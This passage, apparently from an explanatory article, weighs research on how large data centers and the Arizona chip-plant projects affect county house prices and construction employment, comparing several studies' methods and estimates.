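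The distinction matters more as developers build farther from cities. Large data centers due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center, 26% farther than those of 2026, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*. The typical large data center in 2026 had 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. If rural counties gain very little, past averages overstate what the next counties to host data centers can expect.

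### House prices

A large building project can push up house prices if workers move in or if residents earn more. Bahar and Wright's May estimate was a 2% rise, which was not statistically significant. Their Brookings revision puts it at 2% to 5%, or $8,000 to $20,000 on a $400,000 house. Owners gain, but a local electrician who rents and whose pay has not changed is slightly worse off, since rents tend to follow prices.

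Alvarez and colleagues find much larger increases in every period. In their 2020 figures, each unit of data-center growth raised a county's house-price index (1995 = 100) by about 18 points. Host counties had gained about two and a half units on average, which implies an increase of 44 points, or roughly a fifth of the average county's index. Comparing counties within the same state lowers the estimate by only about a quarter. Their 25-year period is longer than the others. However, places with many graduates have also had strong housing demand for reasons unrelated to data centers, and the first version of the instrument may have picked up some of that demand.

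Studies of individual neighborhoods, unlike county comparisons, test whether people mind living near a data center. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reported higher asking or sale prices close to data centers. This correlation may not mean that data centers raise prices, because those in Northern Virginia were built in some of the country's richest suburbs. To address this problem, Liu's *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026) compared homes within 1.5 miles of a completed data center in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect on prices was close to zero. Liu attributes this to the makeup of the sample, so some homes may have gained value while others lost it.

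Liu's result is consistent with the county estimates. If a data center raised prices throughout a county by 3%, homes near the site and homes 7 miles away would both gain 3%, so comparing them would show no effect. Lawrence Yun, chief economist of the National Association of Realtors, told Real Estate News that "there is no single data center effect" and that the number of data centers alone cannot predict home values or jobs.

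### Chip plants in Arizona

No one has yet published a county comparison for a finished gigawatt campus. The nearest substitute is two semiconductor projects in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. The chipmakers TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion there through the 2030s. Like AI data centers, chip plants have dense power and cooling systems, contain equipment worth far more than the building, and employ few people per dollar invested once they open.

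*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Wu and Liu, uses synthetic difference-in-differences to compare changes in Maricopa County with changes in a weighted average of up to 40 similar counties from 2015 to the end of 2025. It measures the effect from TSMC's groundbreaking in April 2021, not from the plant's opening, and includes the contractors who install electrical, plumbing and cooling systems. These choices avoid two of the main problems in the data-center studies.

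| Type of contractor | Gain over the blend, average since groundbreaking | Extra jobs, average | Extra jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential building | 33% | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Electrical, plumbing and other building equipment | 13% | 5,500 | 8,900 |
| Total | | 9,700 | 14,900 |

Equipment contractors accounted for 5,500 of the extra jobs and building firms for the other 4,200. Hicks counted only building firms in his estimate of 195 jobs per data center. If data centers have the same mix, including equipment contractors would raise his figure to about 450. The equipment contractors' share could be higher or lower at a data center, depending on how much of the electrical work contractors do in factories elsewhere.

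Weekly pay in both groups also grew faster than in the blend, but the gap was much smaller than for employment. That is plausible in a large metropolitan area, where contractors can find more workers without raising pay much. Consumer prices rose about 5 percentage points more than in the blend and house prices about 4 points more, though Wu and Liu caution that the pandemic may have affected both.

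Chip plants seem to need more building labor per dollar than data centers do. Wu and Liu note that the companies had carried out less than a quarter of the $300 billion commitment, or under $75 billion. An average of 9,700 extra jobs over four and three-quarter years is about 46,000 job-years, or more than 600 per $1 billion spent. The rough Abilene figure of 12 job-years per megawatt is about 320 per $1 billion of a data center's full cost, including computers.

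Some of the 9,700 jobs in the Arizona estimate may be data-center jobs. Phoenix is a large data-center market, with about 4% of the country's mapped sites according to Real Estate News, and a general contractor building a data center has the same industry code as one building a chip plant. Nonresidential building in Maricopa also began to pull ahead of the blend in 2017, and again between TSMC's announcement and its groundbreaking. Wu and Liu think hiring may have started during planning, which would make their estimate too low, but if the early growth came from a wider Phoenix building boom, the estimate would be too high.

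The comparison group excludes Maricopa's six neighboring counties because workers might commute from them. This keeps commuting from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't show how many of the extra workers came from projects in those counties.

The number of jobs added depends heavily on project size. An earlier study by Erten and colleagues, which Wu and Liu cite, found an average of 140 to 200 extra nonresidential construction jobs per county across all the counties that the federal chip subsidies might affect. That is close to Hicks's 195 for a Texas data center. In Maricopa, which has the largest projects, the figure for nonresidential building was 4,200, more than twenty times as many. Averages from ordinary data centers may be an equally poor guide to the effects of a gigawatt campus on its county.
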